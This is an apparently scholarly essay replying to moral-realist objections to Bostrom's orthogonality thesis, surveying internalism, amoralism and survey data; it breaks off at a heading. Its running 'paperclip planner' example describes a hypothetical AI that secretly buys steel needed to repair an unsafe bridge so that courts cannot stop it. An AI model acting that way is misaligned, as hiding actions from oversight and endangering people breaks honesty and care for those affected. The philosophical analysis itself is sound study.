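# Knowing What There Is Reason to Do Without Being Moved: A Reply to Realist Objections to the Orthogonality Thesis

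## The orthogonality thesis, the realist objection and the reply

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how a system's intelligence relates to its aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave it its standard form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and on a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point represents a possible agent. A highly intelligent system might aim at human happiness, or equally at calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

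The thesis attracts attention mainly because of what it would mean for a superintelligence, which Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) points out that the argument that such a system could endanger humanity assumes that it could have bad goals. If great intelligence brought good goals with it, there would be much less to fear. Many people seem to expect that it would, and Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be safer and more moral. Some philosophers argue from moral realism to a similar conclusion, and the usual reply is that a machine might know what it ought to do without being moved to do it.

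### What the thesis claims

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. Most of what people and machines pursue is instrumental. A factory's control system, for example, may seek cheap electricity, but only because that helps the factory produce more.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. The ends don't have to be worth having. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would rather face agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be flawless at planning to get what he prefers, and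 intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires only that kind of skill.

Some critics think too much depends on this definition. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk needs two notions of intelligence, because the prediction that machines will overtake humanity concerns general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence. In their view, a machine with general intelligence should be able to ask whether its goals are sensible, as people can. Dung replies that having this ability does not give a system any motive to use it.

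Defining "intelligence" to include good judgment about ends would make the thesis false by definition, but little would follow from that. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a machine able to build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would capture the whole energy output of a star, is equally powerful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. To challenge Bostrom, then, a realist has to show that skill at prediction and planning gives an agent good ends.

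The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for some minor exceptions, which give the realist objection little support. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The phrase "in principle" is more important, because the thesis concerns what is possible. Yudkowsky words it as the claim that at least one agent in the whole space of possible designs has the intelligence and the goal in question. A single workable design for a highly intelligent paperclip maker would prove the claim for that goal, whereas a refutation would have to rule out every design. How likely anyone is to build such an agent, and how hard it would be, are separate questions. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen final goal might be difficult in practice,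 even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

Critics and defenders both lose sight of this distinction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may well be right about the systems people will actually build, but the thesis could still be true. Dung considers a related suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may be closely connected to learning in general. In that case, very capable systems would by default acquire moral abilities as well. Dung notes that this is strictly compatible with the thesis but conflicts with its spirit, since it would make a badly motivated superintelligence improbable. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, defenders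 argue for the modest claim about possibility and then proceed as though they had shown hostile AI to be likely.

Some versions of the thesis are stronger. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make enormous numbers of them without any special intellectual difficulty, and a system that makes paperclips without payment has the same problem to solve. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way, which is a much stronger claim than that one could exist. Realists tend to attack these stronger claims. The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* attacks the view that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals, but concedes in a note that its argument does not work against the claim that a paperclip-maximizing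 agent exists somewhere in the space of designs. So a realist may accept that an unmoved superintelligence is possible and still maintain that it would be rare.

### Reasons and motives

The word "reason" has two uses here, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone is moved by it. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a British finance minister, the Chancellor, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, and may also be why the Chancellor introduces it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. The fact about obesity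 still counts in favour of the tax, but it is not her motivating reason.

Someone may not be moved by a normative reason because they do not know about it. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) gives the example of someone who jumps into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice is a reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate the jumper, who is unaware of it. For the orthogonality debate, we need a case in which the agent knows about the reason and is still not moved. The corrupt Chancellor comes closer, since she may have read every report on child obesity, but the example does not rule out that the reports move her a little.

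*Realism* here means the view that morality or reason requires some ends regardless of what anyone wants or thinks. *Moral Motivation* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines realism more loosely, as the view that moral judgments can be true or false and some of them are true. That definition would admit moral truths that depend on human attitudes, which would be of little use against Bostrom because the objection depends on truths that hold for a machine whatever its goals are.

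*Internalism* is the view that judging an act right or required is necessarily connected with being motivated to do it. For example, according to internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that stealing is wrong without being at least minimally motivated not to steal (Lu 2026, *Meta-ethics and AI*). Weaker versions make exceptions for agents who are irrational or psychologically abnormal. *Externalism* is the view that moral judgment motivates only with the help of something else, such as a desire to do what is right. An externalist can therefore accept that someone sincerely judges stealing to be wrong but has no motivation not to steal.

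Realism is a view about what morality or reason requires, and internalism is a view about the psychology of whoever makes the judgment, so a philosopher can hold either without the other. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were almost evenly divided on motivation, with 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, although the survey figures do not show this. If so, a fair number of realists do not believe that objective moral truths move everyone who knows them.

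### The objection and the reply

The realist objection assumes that realism is true and that people can discover what is worth pursuing. A system that is better than every human at physics and mathematics should then be better at ethics too. It would discover that covering the Earth with paperclip factories is not worth doing, and so it would pursue something better. Very intelligent systems would therefore end up with good goals, and the orthogonality thesis would be false. Olle Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines moral realism as one of four possible problems for Bostrom's account.

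Proponents of the motivational reply accept nearly all of this but reject the last step. Dung reads the thesis as compatible with intelligence and moral reasoning going together. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to maximize paperclips, it has no motive to act on its conclusions, and usually no motive to change its goal, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom drew the same distinction in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its original motivations would be up to its designers. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* relies on moral beliefs constraining final goals, and grants that a strong form of externalism would block this step in its argument.

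David Hume's claim that belief alone cannot motivate anyone would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it.

Bostrom has a different fallback defence. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a system might have perfect instrumental rationality and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. Such a system would go wrong because it didn't fully understand the moral facts. The motivational reply is bolder, and so easier to attack, because it holds that a machine could have the moral knowledge without being moved by it. If that reply fails, Bostrom's fallback would still be available, though a realist could then ask how a mind that is superb at finding things out could keep missing facts of this one kind.

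### The paperclip planner

The standard example in this literature, Bostrom's system whose only fundamental goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, helps show what the reply commits its defenders to. The version described here, the paperclip planner, adds some detail about the role moral knowledge plays in how the system works.

The planner has two main parts. One is a world-model, which predicts what would happen under each available plan. The other is an action selector, which ranks each plan π only by E[*N* | π], the expected number of paperclips *N* given that plan, and carries out the plan at the top. The world-model also contains an answer, correct by stipulation, to the question "What is there most reason to do?", and the planner uses this answer to predict what people will do.

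Suppose one plan is to buy up a town's steel, including the steel that engineers need to repair an unsafe bridge. Without interference, this plan would yield 10 million paperclips. The world-model contains the correct verdict that there is decisive reason not to do it. Together with the model's information about engineers and judges, this verdict implies a 70% chance that somebody will object and a court will stop production at 1 million. The expected yield is then 0.3 × 10 million plus 0.7 × 1 million, or 3.7 million. A rival plan that uses only scrap metal yields 6 million, so the planner buys scrap. Now suppose the planner could buy the steel in secret, which would cut the chance of a court order to 10%. The expected yield rises to 9.1 million, so the planner takes the bridge steel, even though the moral verdict in its world-model is unchanged.

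The verdict influences what the planner does, but only as evidence about how other people will behave. The planner is unmoved by the verdict in the sense that changing it, while leaving every prediction about people the same, would not change the ranking of plans.

It matters that the paperclip planner's answers to moral questions are stipulated to be correct. Yudkowsky's closest equivalent predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about value, and otherwise computes only consequences for paperclips. A realist could fairly object that such a machine has learned about human talk and may have missed the moral truth altogether. The paperclip planner leaves less room for that objection, because its world-model has the right answer even where most people are mistaken. The planner can use that answer, for instance to forecast how opinion will change as people think the question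 through. A realist can still dispute whether having the right answer in this way amounts to recognizing a reason.

A critic might deny that such a system is possible, holding that nothing could contain correct answers about what there is most reason to do unless those answers also directly affected its choices. If true, this claim threatens the orthogonality thesis. Other critics would accept that the machine could exist but object, for example, to describing its answers as real moral judgments or to calling it fully rational. Yudkowsky lists responses of both kinds, including the suggestion that the machine does not "truly understand" morality even though this lack of understanding never leads it to a false prediction. An objection to the description may be sound, but it does not contradict Bostrom, because the machine would still rank its plans as before and take the steel.

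## The realist objection premise by premise

The realist objection needs four premises:

1. Morality or reason requires some ends, whatever anyone wants or thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would come to know which ends these are.
3. Whoever knows that morality or reason requires an end is moved to pursue it.
4. This motive is strong enough to govern what the system does.

If all four premises are true, a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue the ends that morality or reason requires, and the orthogonality thesis is false. Premise 1 is realism and premise 3 is the motivational premise. Below, premise 2 is called "knowability" and premise 4 is called "strength."

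Because the thesis concerns what is possible, each premise has to hold for every possible system above some level of intelligence.

Some critics of the thesis don't rely on realism. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, for instance, argues from evolution.

### Why realism and knowability are not enough

The first two premises aren't the whole argument, though they are easily mistaken for it. Even if paperclips really aren't worth making, and a machine is clever enough to find this out, it doesn't follow that the machine will stop making them.

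The paperclip planner's world-model contains the correct verdict that there is decisive reason to leave the bridge steel alone, so the first two premises, realism and knowability, both hold in its case. The planner takes the steel anyway, because it ranks plans only by expected paperclips. Neither premise rules this out, so anyone who thinks the planner is impossible must be relying on a further claim about how knowledge affects action.

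Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a similar example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win games of Go. The machine could work out that killing all humans would increase the number of violations of the Ten Commandments. Häggström suggests it would likely react with "Yes, but so what", since it cares about Go, not the Commandments. A different reaction would be more plausible if the Ten Commandments were the objectively true morality, but realism alone would not produce it, as Häggström had already argued in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*.

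A realist may reply that imagining such machines proves very little. We can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects the theory of evolution, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to reject it. This is a fair point against anyone who treats the paperclip maximizer as a forecast. But the reasoner who rejects evolution has a false belief, which more evidence or clearer thinking should correct. The planner has no false belief about what is worth doing, so there is no such mistake for better reasoning to correct.

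Critics sometimes supply the missing premises by defining an intelligent system as one that is moved by whatever it knows there is reason to do. They would still have to show that a machine that can out-plan people must be intelligent in this richer sense. Otherwise they would be switching between two senses of "intelligent", which is the fault Müller and Cannon find in the standard case for existential risk.

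The word "rational" raises the same difficulty. Perhaps a fully rational system would stop pursuing paperclips once it learned that they weren't worth making, just as a fully rational person would stop being indifferent to future Tuesdays. But this definition of "rational" includes the motivational premise, so the critic still needs to show that a system with superb skill at prediction and planning must be fully rational in this sense.

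### Being moved and being moved enough

The fourth premise gets less attention than the third, partly because people often use the word "internalism" for both. Dung's reconstruction of the objection combines realism with the claim that we can know moral truths and a strong form of internalism, which makes no exceptions for irrational or psychologically abnormal agents. Dung notes that many internalists do make such exceptions, a view known as conditional internalism, and that on many internalist views other motives can override the moral one. So a critic who establishes internalism may have shown only that a superintelligence would have some motivation to do the right thing.

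When the planner can buy the bridge steel in secret, the expected yield is 9.1 million paperclips, against 6 million from scrap metal. The action selector can be given a moral motive by making it subtract a penalty *m* from the score of any plan that the world-model classes as wrong. If *m* is 1 million, the secret purchase scores 8.1 million and scrap scores 6 million, so the planner still buys the steel.

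The moral verdict now moves this modified planner. If the verdict changed while every prediction about people stayed the same, the score would change by a million, which would change the choice if the plans' scores were closer. If the steel had yielded only 6.5 million, the planner would have left it for the engineers. In the original case, the planner leaves the steel alone only if the penalty exceeds 3.1 million. A penalty of 3.1 million would not change the choice if some larger wrong offered 100 million more paperclips than the best permissible plan.

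A moral motive of fixed strength therefore satisfies the motivational premise, but it is outweighed once enough paperclips are at stake. To guarantee good conduct, the motive would have to override all others, or at least grow with the stakes. Internalism, as philosophers usually define it, doesn't require the motive to do either.

### How critics fill the gap

Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, calls the argument the "motivating belief objection". Its first premise is that some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them. If more intelligent beings have more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have certain goals and cannot have others. The argument doesn't have to be about morality, but Danaher thinks it is particularly powerful when combined with realism, because an intelligent being would presumably acquire more true beliefs about the moral facts too.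 The motivational premise is explicit in this version. The argument also relies on a generalization about true beliefs that might fail for moral ones, since a system could know far more than any human and still know nothing about what is worth doing.

Häggström calls the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Its three parts are that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent who knows it is compelled to act on it. He calls the second part "moral cognitivism", although philosophers normally use that term for the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. The third part, which he calls "moral internalism", is stronger than the usual view of that name. It combines the motivational premise with the strength premise, so evidence for ordinary internalism supports only part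 of it.

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but concedes that most of his defence of the orthogonality thesis would fail if the Tall Order were true. For example, he had argued that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the realist denies.

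He also describes a middle position, which he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A superintelligence's final goal may change as the system reflects. According to the orthogonality thesis, the system could settle on almost any goal. Under the Tall Order, it could settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. On the middle position, there might be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, in which case designers would have less freedom than Bostrom supposes and would need to start the system with a goal close to a good one.

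Even the full Tall Order would not guarantee that humanity survives. If the true morality required everyone to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. Häggström takes this example from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom suggests as a compromise that people keep the Milky Way and give up nearly everything else.

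The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* includes an explicit motivational premise and defends it in two ways in a note. First, when an ideally rational agent judges something wrong, there is a decisive reason for that agent not to adopt it as a final end. This is a claim about normative reasons, so we can use it to predict what a superintelligence will do only if we already know that the system is ideally rational and that such agents act on decisive reasons. Second, moral beliefs give sufficiently rational agents some motivation, which other motivations could outweigh. The essay accepts that, on this second defence, even perfectly rational, intelligent agents might not be moral.

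The essay concludes only that superintelligent agents are *likely* to be moral, and it reaches this through a chain of correlations. A commenter objects that the links describe tendencies, which may be weak. Correlations also don't pass reliably along a chain. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral belief, and true moral belief has a correlation of 0.5 with good goals. The correlation between intelligence and good goals could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. We would need to know more about how the three are related to show that more intelligent systems tend to have better goals.

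The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, also argues for a tendency. He rejects only what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis, and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in its place. He thinks intelligence can exist without good goals, but that somebody normally has to make an effort to separate them. His main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He argues that anyone who regards knowledge as a means of moral improvement cannot accept the practical version of the thesis. He also finds it odd that a paperclip maximizer would master moral philosophy to deceive people more effectively, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

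That concession does not affect Bostrom's claim about possibility. As for the practical version, the people in the history of education mostly cared about others to some extent before they were taught anything. Learning may have redirected their concern to new groups without creating it, and a paperclip maximizer would have no such concern to redirect. Aaronson suggests, as a partial answer, that future systems may have several goals, or changeable ones. He thinks that a system whose goals included pursuing and applying wisdom would not cause the paperclip catastrophe. This hope may be sensible, but it depends on the system having the right sort of motive from the start, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis can agree with it.

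In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) supports knowability with an analogy to mathematics. Humans, machines and extraterrestrials would all agree about a correct proof, and if moral truths are real in the same way, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will come to agree about values. Sekatskaya then argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is "a genuine moral agent", the AI will align with the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

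The phrase "genuine moral agent" has to supply both the motivational premise and strength, and it is doubtful that it can. Sekatskaya insists that recognizing an obligation is fundamentally different from being necessitated to act on it. Moral agents can break moral laws, which is why we can blame them when they do. A machine could then be a genuine moral agent, know exactly what it ought to do, and do something else. Sekatskaya adds that moral agents have a duty to pursue the good, but having a duty to do something doesn't guarantee that an agent will do it. If "genuine moral agent" instead meant an agent that reliably does what it ought to do, we would need a reason to expect a superintelligence to be one.

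### Bostrom's ways out

Bostrom anticipated objections of this kind in 2012. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he argued, the orthogonality thesis could still be true in several ways:

- The system might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motive its beliefs produce.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it, however intelligent the system became.
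- The system's constitution might be so alien that it had no clear counterparts to human beliefs and desires, although it still steered the world towards a goal.
- The system might lack a faculty that full rationality or full comprehension of the moral facts requires. This is his fallback defence.

Overriding desires challenge the strength premise. For example, the moral verdict moves the planner with a penalty of 1 million, but paperclips outweigh it. Missing beliefs and missing faculties challenge the knowability premise. An alien constitution would make it hard to apply premises about knowing and being moved at all.

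Danaher expects a staunch realist to reject the appeal to overriding desires and reply that moral beliefs would most likely override the desires. That reply asserts the strength premise without arguing for it. Danaher finds the point about missing beliefs more interesting, because a system might not need true beliefs about everything to get what it wants. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued similarly that evolution selects for survival and so need not produce minds that form true beliefs. People building an AI system would presumably try to make its beliefs accurate, which counts in the realist's favour. But Bostrom needs only the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs in the area that matters, and Danaher thinks this claim is harder to defeat. Danaher finds it hard to imagine a machine with nothing like beliefs or desires, but allows that one may be possible.

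The missing-faculty defence grants that full comprehension may motivate but rejects knowability, whereas the motivational reply rejects the motivational premise. Together they raise a problem for the realist, who needs a single sense of "know" that makes both premises true, because the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in each. If knowing requires only having the right answer and being able to use it, as the planner does, then knowability is quite plausible for a superintelligence, but the planner looks like a counterexample to the motivational premise. If knowing requires comprehending the moral facts in a way that always motivates, then the motivational premise is safe, but skill at prediction and planning might never produce this kind of knowledge.

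### How likely are all four premises?

One could estimate the strength of the objection by multiplying the 2020 PhilPapers shares that Dung cites for metaethicists, 65.35% for realism and 41.18% for internalism. The result is about 27%.

The survey measured how many philosophers favour a view, which is at best indirect evidence that the view is true, so this number is not the probability that realism and internalism are both true. The survey's results page shows support for internalism falling from about 35% to 30% between 2009 and 2020 in comparable groups of philosophers, but it would be strange to conclude that internalism became five percentage points less likely to be true. The question also asked only about "internalism or externalism", with no separate option for conditional internalism. Someone who thinks that moral judgments motivate practically rational people could therefore answer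 "internalism" without believing anything that rules out the planner.

The 27% figure is also an unreliable estimate of how many metaethicists accept both views, because multiplying the shares assumes that realists are as likely as everyone else to be internalists. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be anywhere from about 6.5%, if the two groups share as few members as possible, to 41%, if every internalist is also a realist.

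Dung thinks realists lean towards externalism, and there is a natural reason why they would. Realists usually treat moral judgments as beliefs about facts. If they also agree with Hume that belief alone cannot motivate, they must conclude that moral judgments cannot motivate by themselves, which leads to externalism. If only 30% of realists were internalists, for example, about 20% of metaethicists (0.65 × 0.30) would hold both views. Around 62% of metaethicists who aren't realists would then have to be internalists for the total to reach 41%.

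A better method is to count the people who gave both answers. The online post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* does this for philosophers who made their answers to the 2009 survey public. It leaves out anyone without a definite view on realism, internalism or cognitivism. Of the rest, 66% did not combine all three, so about 34% did. This is higher than 27%, but the two figures aren't comparable, partly because leaving out the undecided raises the shares of those who remain.

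The author presents the 66% as the share of philosophers who accept the orthogonality thesis, but commenters gave good reasons to doubt this. Many respondents were probably thinking of humans when they answered the question about internalism. The survey did not ask whether every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truth. A person can also reject the orthogonality thesis without being a moral realist. One participant in the discussion accepted several of these objections and thought the correct figure could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

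Someone who wants a credence in the whole argument should take the premises in order, and ask how likely each would be if the earlier ones were true. With R for realism, K for knowability, M for the motivational premise and S for strength, the calculation is

P(R, K, M and S) = P(R) × P(K | R) × P(M | R, K) × P(S | R, K, M).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives realism a credence of 0.6, knowability 0.7 given realism, the motivational premise 0.3 given both, and strength 0.5 given the other three. The product is 6.3%. Becoming certain of realism, with the conditional credences unchanged, would raise it only to 10.5%. Doubling the credence in the motivational premise to 0.6 instead would raise it to 12.6%. A much more confident critic who chose 0.85, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 would still get only about 43%.

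The realists' leaning towards externalism affects the third of these numbers, which is the probability that the motivational premise is true *if realism is true*. Someone whose grounds for realism also favour externalism should set it lower than their general credence in internalism.

These products apply only to the argument with all four premises, and the orthogonality thesis could be false for some other reason. A low product also doesn't mean that a superintelligence would probably be bad, since its designers might succeed in giving it good goals. Häggström adds that it isn't clear how to assign probabilities to metaethical claims. He still thinks we should give the Tall Order a probability between zero and one, which lowers the estimated risk from superintelligence without eliminating it. Danaher has some sympathy for the motivating belief objection, but given the uncertainty and the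 stakes, he advises people to proceed for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

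## How closely moral judgment is tied to motivation

Philosophers devised most versions of internalism to allow for people who know what they ought to do but are not moved to do it. A realist who wants to use the motivational premise has to say which version supports it.

### Versions of internalism

The simplest version is *unconditional internalism*, which *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) defines as the view that anyone who judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, at least a little. Internalists usually mean that this link follows from what a moral judgment is, so it should hold for machines as well as for people.

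*Conditional internalism* restricts the link to agents who meet some condition. Björklund and colleagues describe three popular conditions. Some internalists require the agent to be psychologically normal. Michael Smith, whose 1994 book *The Moral Problem* is central to much of this debate, requires practical rationality. On his view, someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Others, including John McDowell, require a kind of moral perceptiveness, so that someone who is unmoved has not fully seen what makes the act right.

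According to *defeasible internalism*, moral judgments motivate unless something interferes. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, states the view with the phrase "all other things are equal", which leaves open what counts as interference. Skorupski (2001) quotes a stricter definition from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, which makes an exception only for people whose motivational disorders affect them more generally. Someone too depressed to eat or answer the phone would qualify, but someone who energetically pursues money and is unmoved only by morality would not.

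*Deferred internalism* loosens the link in another way. Suppose a woman once devoted herself to others and still thinks a life of service is good, but now cares only about herself. She seems to have lost her motivation without changing her mind. Deferred internalists can accept this, because her earlier judgments did motivate her. On a *communal* version, which the philosopher Jon Tresan defends, a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with the same content motivate people in the believer's community, so an individual member may hold a moral belief without being moved by it.

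Externalists deny that there is any necessary link, though they agree that moral judgments usually motivate people.

| View | When moral judgment must come with motivation | What follows for the paperclip planner | Does it supply the motivational premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional internalism | Always | Its verdicts are not moral judgments | Yes, for moral judgments |
| Conditional internalism: normal agents | When the agent is psychologically normal | It may judge correctly and be unmoved, if it is not "normal" | Only for normal agents |
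| Conditional internalism: rational agents | When the agent is practically rational | It may judge correctly and be unmoved, but is then practically irrational | Only for practically rational agents |
| Conditional internalism: perceptive agents | When the agent is morally perceptive | It may judge correctly and be unmoved, but lacks moral perception | Only for perceptive agents |
| Defeasible internalism (Svavarsdóttir's definition) | Unless the agent has a general motivational disorder | Its verdicts are not moral judgments, because it has no such disorder | Yes, except for agents with such a disorder |
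| Deferred internalism | Unless connected judgments, such as the agent's earlier ones, came with motivation | Its verdicts are not moral judgments, unless earlier ones moved it | No |
| Communal internalism | In the community, though not in every member | It may judge correctly and be unmoved, if it belongs to a human community | No |
| Externalism | Never | It may judge correctly and be unmoved, and nothing need be wrong with it | No |

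Defeasible internalism rules out the planner just as unconditional internalism does, even though it seems milder. The planner pursues paperclips tirelessly, so a general lack of motivation can't explain its indifference to the bridge.

Even the versions that supply the premise do not show that the planner is impossible. They imply that its correct verdicts about the bridge steel are not moral judgments, and an internalist can say this while still expecting the planner to take the steel. In Tresan's comparison, every planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because we don't call something a planet unless it does. Nothing in the nature of a planet holds it in orbit. Tresan argues that the usual intuitions in favour of internalism support, at most, a necessity of this kind. If that is right, they concern when to call a belief a moral judgment, whereas the realist needs a link that would change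 what the machine does.

### Amoralists and the depressed

An amoralist is someone who seems to make sincere moral judgments but is not motivated by them at all. In the 1980s the philosopher David Brink used amoralists to argue against internalism. If moral judgments motivated people as a matter of conceptual necessity, an amoralist would be as inconceivable as a married bachelor. But we can conceive of amoralists, and their question, "Why should I be moral?", makes sense. Brink concluded that moral motivation depends on contingent facts about people. If sympathy is deep and widespread among humans, as Hume thought, most people will have some desire to do what morality requires, but there could be exceptions.

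Svavarsdóttir's example of an amoralist is Patrick, whose acquaintance Virginia tells him that he has a duty to help some politically persecuted strangers. Patrick agrees, and he seems to be good at moral reasoning, but he doesn't care at all. An internalist might say that Patrick has a moral motive too weak to show in his behaviour, or that he isn't really making a moral judgment. Svavarsdóttir finds these explanations less plausible than the externalist one, but her argument doesn't depend on this. According to Wallace (2001), she thinks that anyone who rules out a possible explanation in advance has to justify doing so, and that internalists can justify it only by assuming internalism. Wallace and Skorupski both think morality and motivation are more closely connected than Svavarsdóttir does, but both accept that someone like Patrick is possible.

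Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, disagrees and defends the unconditional version of internalism. Milevski says a counterexample would require a person who is competent with moral concepts, judges sincerely, and completely lacks the motivation to act on the judgment. The last condition is very hard to establish in a human being, because someone who fails to act may have had a weak motive that lost to a stronger one.

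This difficulty doesn't arise for the planner, because we know from its design that it has no hidden moral motive, however weak. But it is much less clear that a machine is competent with moral concepts or judges sincerely, and an internalist would object on those grounds.

Patrick is cynical, which makes it easier to doubt that he means what he says. Cases of depression are more sympathetic, and they persuaded many internalists to add conditions to their view. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Alfred Mele both discuss such cases. BEARS, an online review service at Brown University, quotes Mele's example of a woman who has helped her ailing uncle for years because she believes it is her duty. Her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she becomes severely depressed. It seems possible that she still believes she ought to help her uncle but now has no motivation to do it. Mele (1997)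 directed the argument mainly against combining "constitutive internalism" with the view that moral judgments are beliefs. Constitutive internalism holds that believing one is morally required to act is itself a motivation to act. Smith's version of internalism is compatible with this case, because it allows the woman to be practically irrational while she is depressed.

Philosophers still disagree about how much these cases prove. According to *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011), the listlessness is a credible counterexample only if it comes from the actual clinical disorder, not a hypothetical one. In *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, Swartzer (2015) argues that an assumption the externalist needs here would also raise a problem for desires. This seems fair, since depressed people may also stop acting on what they want. But if a state can be of a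 motivating kind and still fail to motivate, the same could be true of moral beliefs in some possible machine.

### What the conditions cost the realist

Each condition makes internalism more believable as a view about people but less useful against the orthogonality thesis. The realist objection has to cover every sufficiently intelligent system, so a conditional internalist must also claim that every such system meets the condition.

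Psychological normality is harder to define for a planner than for human beings, in whom depression and exhaustion are recognizable departures from the way people usually deliberate and act. If the standard is how this type of machine works when it is in good order, the planner is normal, and the internalist must again deny that its verdicts are moral judgments. If the standard is a healthy human being, the planner is not normal, and skill at prediction and planning gives us no reason to expect it to be.

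Practical rationality is more promising because it sounds like something an intelligent system would have, but much depends on how it is defined. Adina Roskies, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, objects that if being practically rational just means desiring to act as one judges best, then Smith's thesis is trivial, because it amounts to the claim that people who want to do what they judge best want to do it. If rationality is defined more thinly, as skill at choosing means to ends, the planner is already rational. The realist needs a notion of rationality that is neither trivial nor so demanding that a capable machine could easily lack it. Christine Korsgaard's requirement that reasons be able to move rational agents is one attempt to provide it.

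As for moral perceptiveness, a machine might simply not have it. This is close to Bostrom's fallback defence, the appeal to a missing faculty.

Wallace proposes a version of internalism in which agents are necessarily motivated to act as morality requires, to the extent that they deliberate correctly and are practically rational. In reply, Svavarsdóttir (2001) interprets this "necessarily" as an "ought", meaning that rational agents should be motivated by their moral judgments and we can criticize them if they aren't. She finds this compatible with her own view that such motivation depends on a desire that a person may lack. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could agree with both of them, since the planner might deserve this criticism and still take the steel.

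Wallace also distinguishes two ways to understand Patrick. Patrick might accept that his duty to the strangers counts strongly in favour of helping them and still not care, in which case he is irrational. Or he might accept that he has the duty but deny that it gives him any reason to help, which Wallace thinks is the more natural way to understand a moral cynic. The planner is not a cynic of this kind, because its world-model contains a verdict about what there is most reason to do. An amoralist who doubts that morality provides reasons is therefore only a partial precedent for the planner.

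Skorupski accepts that believing one has most reason to do something typically motivates, but thinks the belief can go "motivationally dead". A driver notices that the car is low on petrol, thinks "I should stop at the next petrol station", and then drives past it. The driver's failure to stop doesn't involve doubts about morality, and the driver may have no doubts about the reasons either. Someone could even agree about what they have most reason to do and still ask what that has to do with them. Such a person would be unusual, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that they be possible.

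### Smith's fetishism argument

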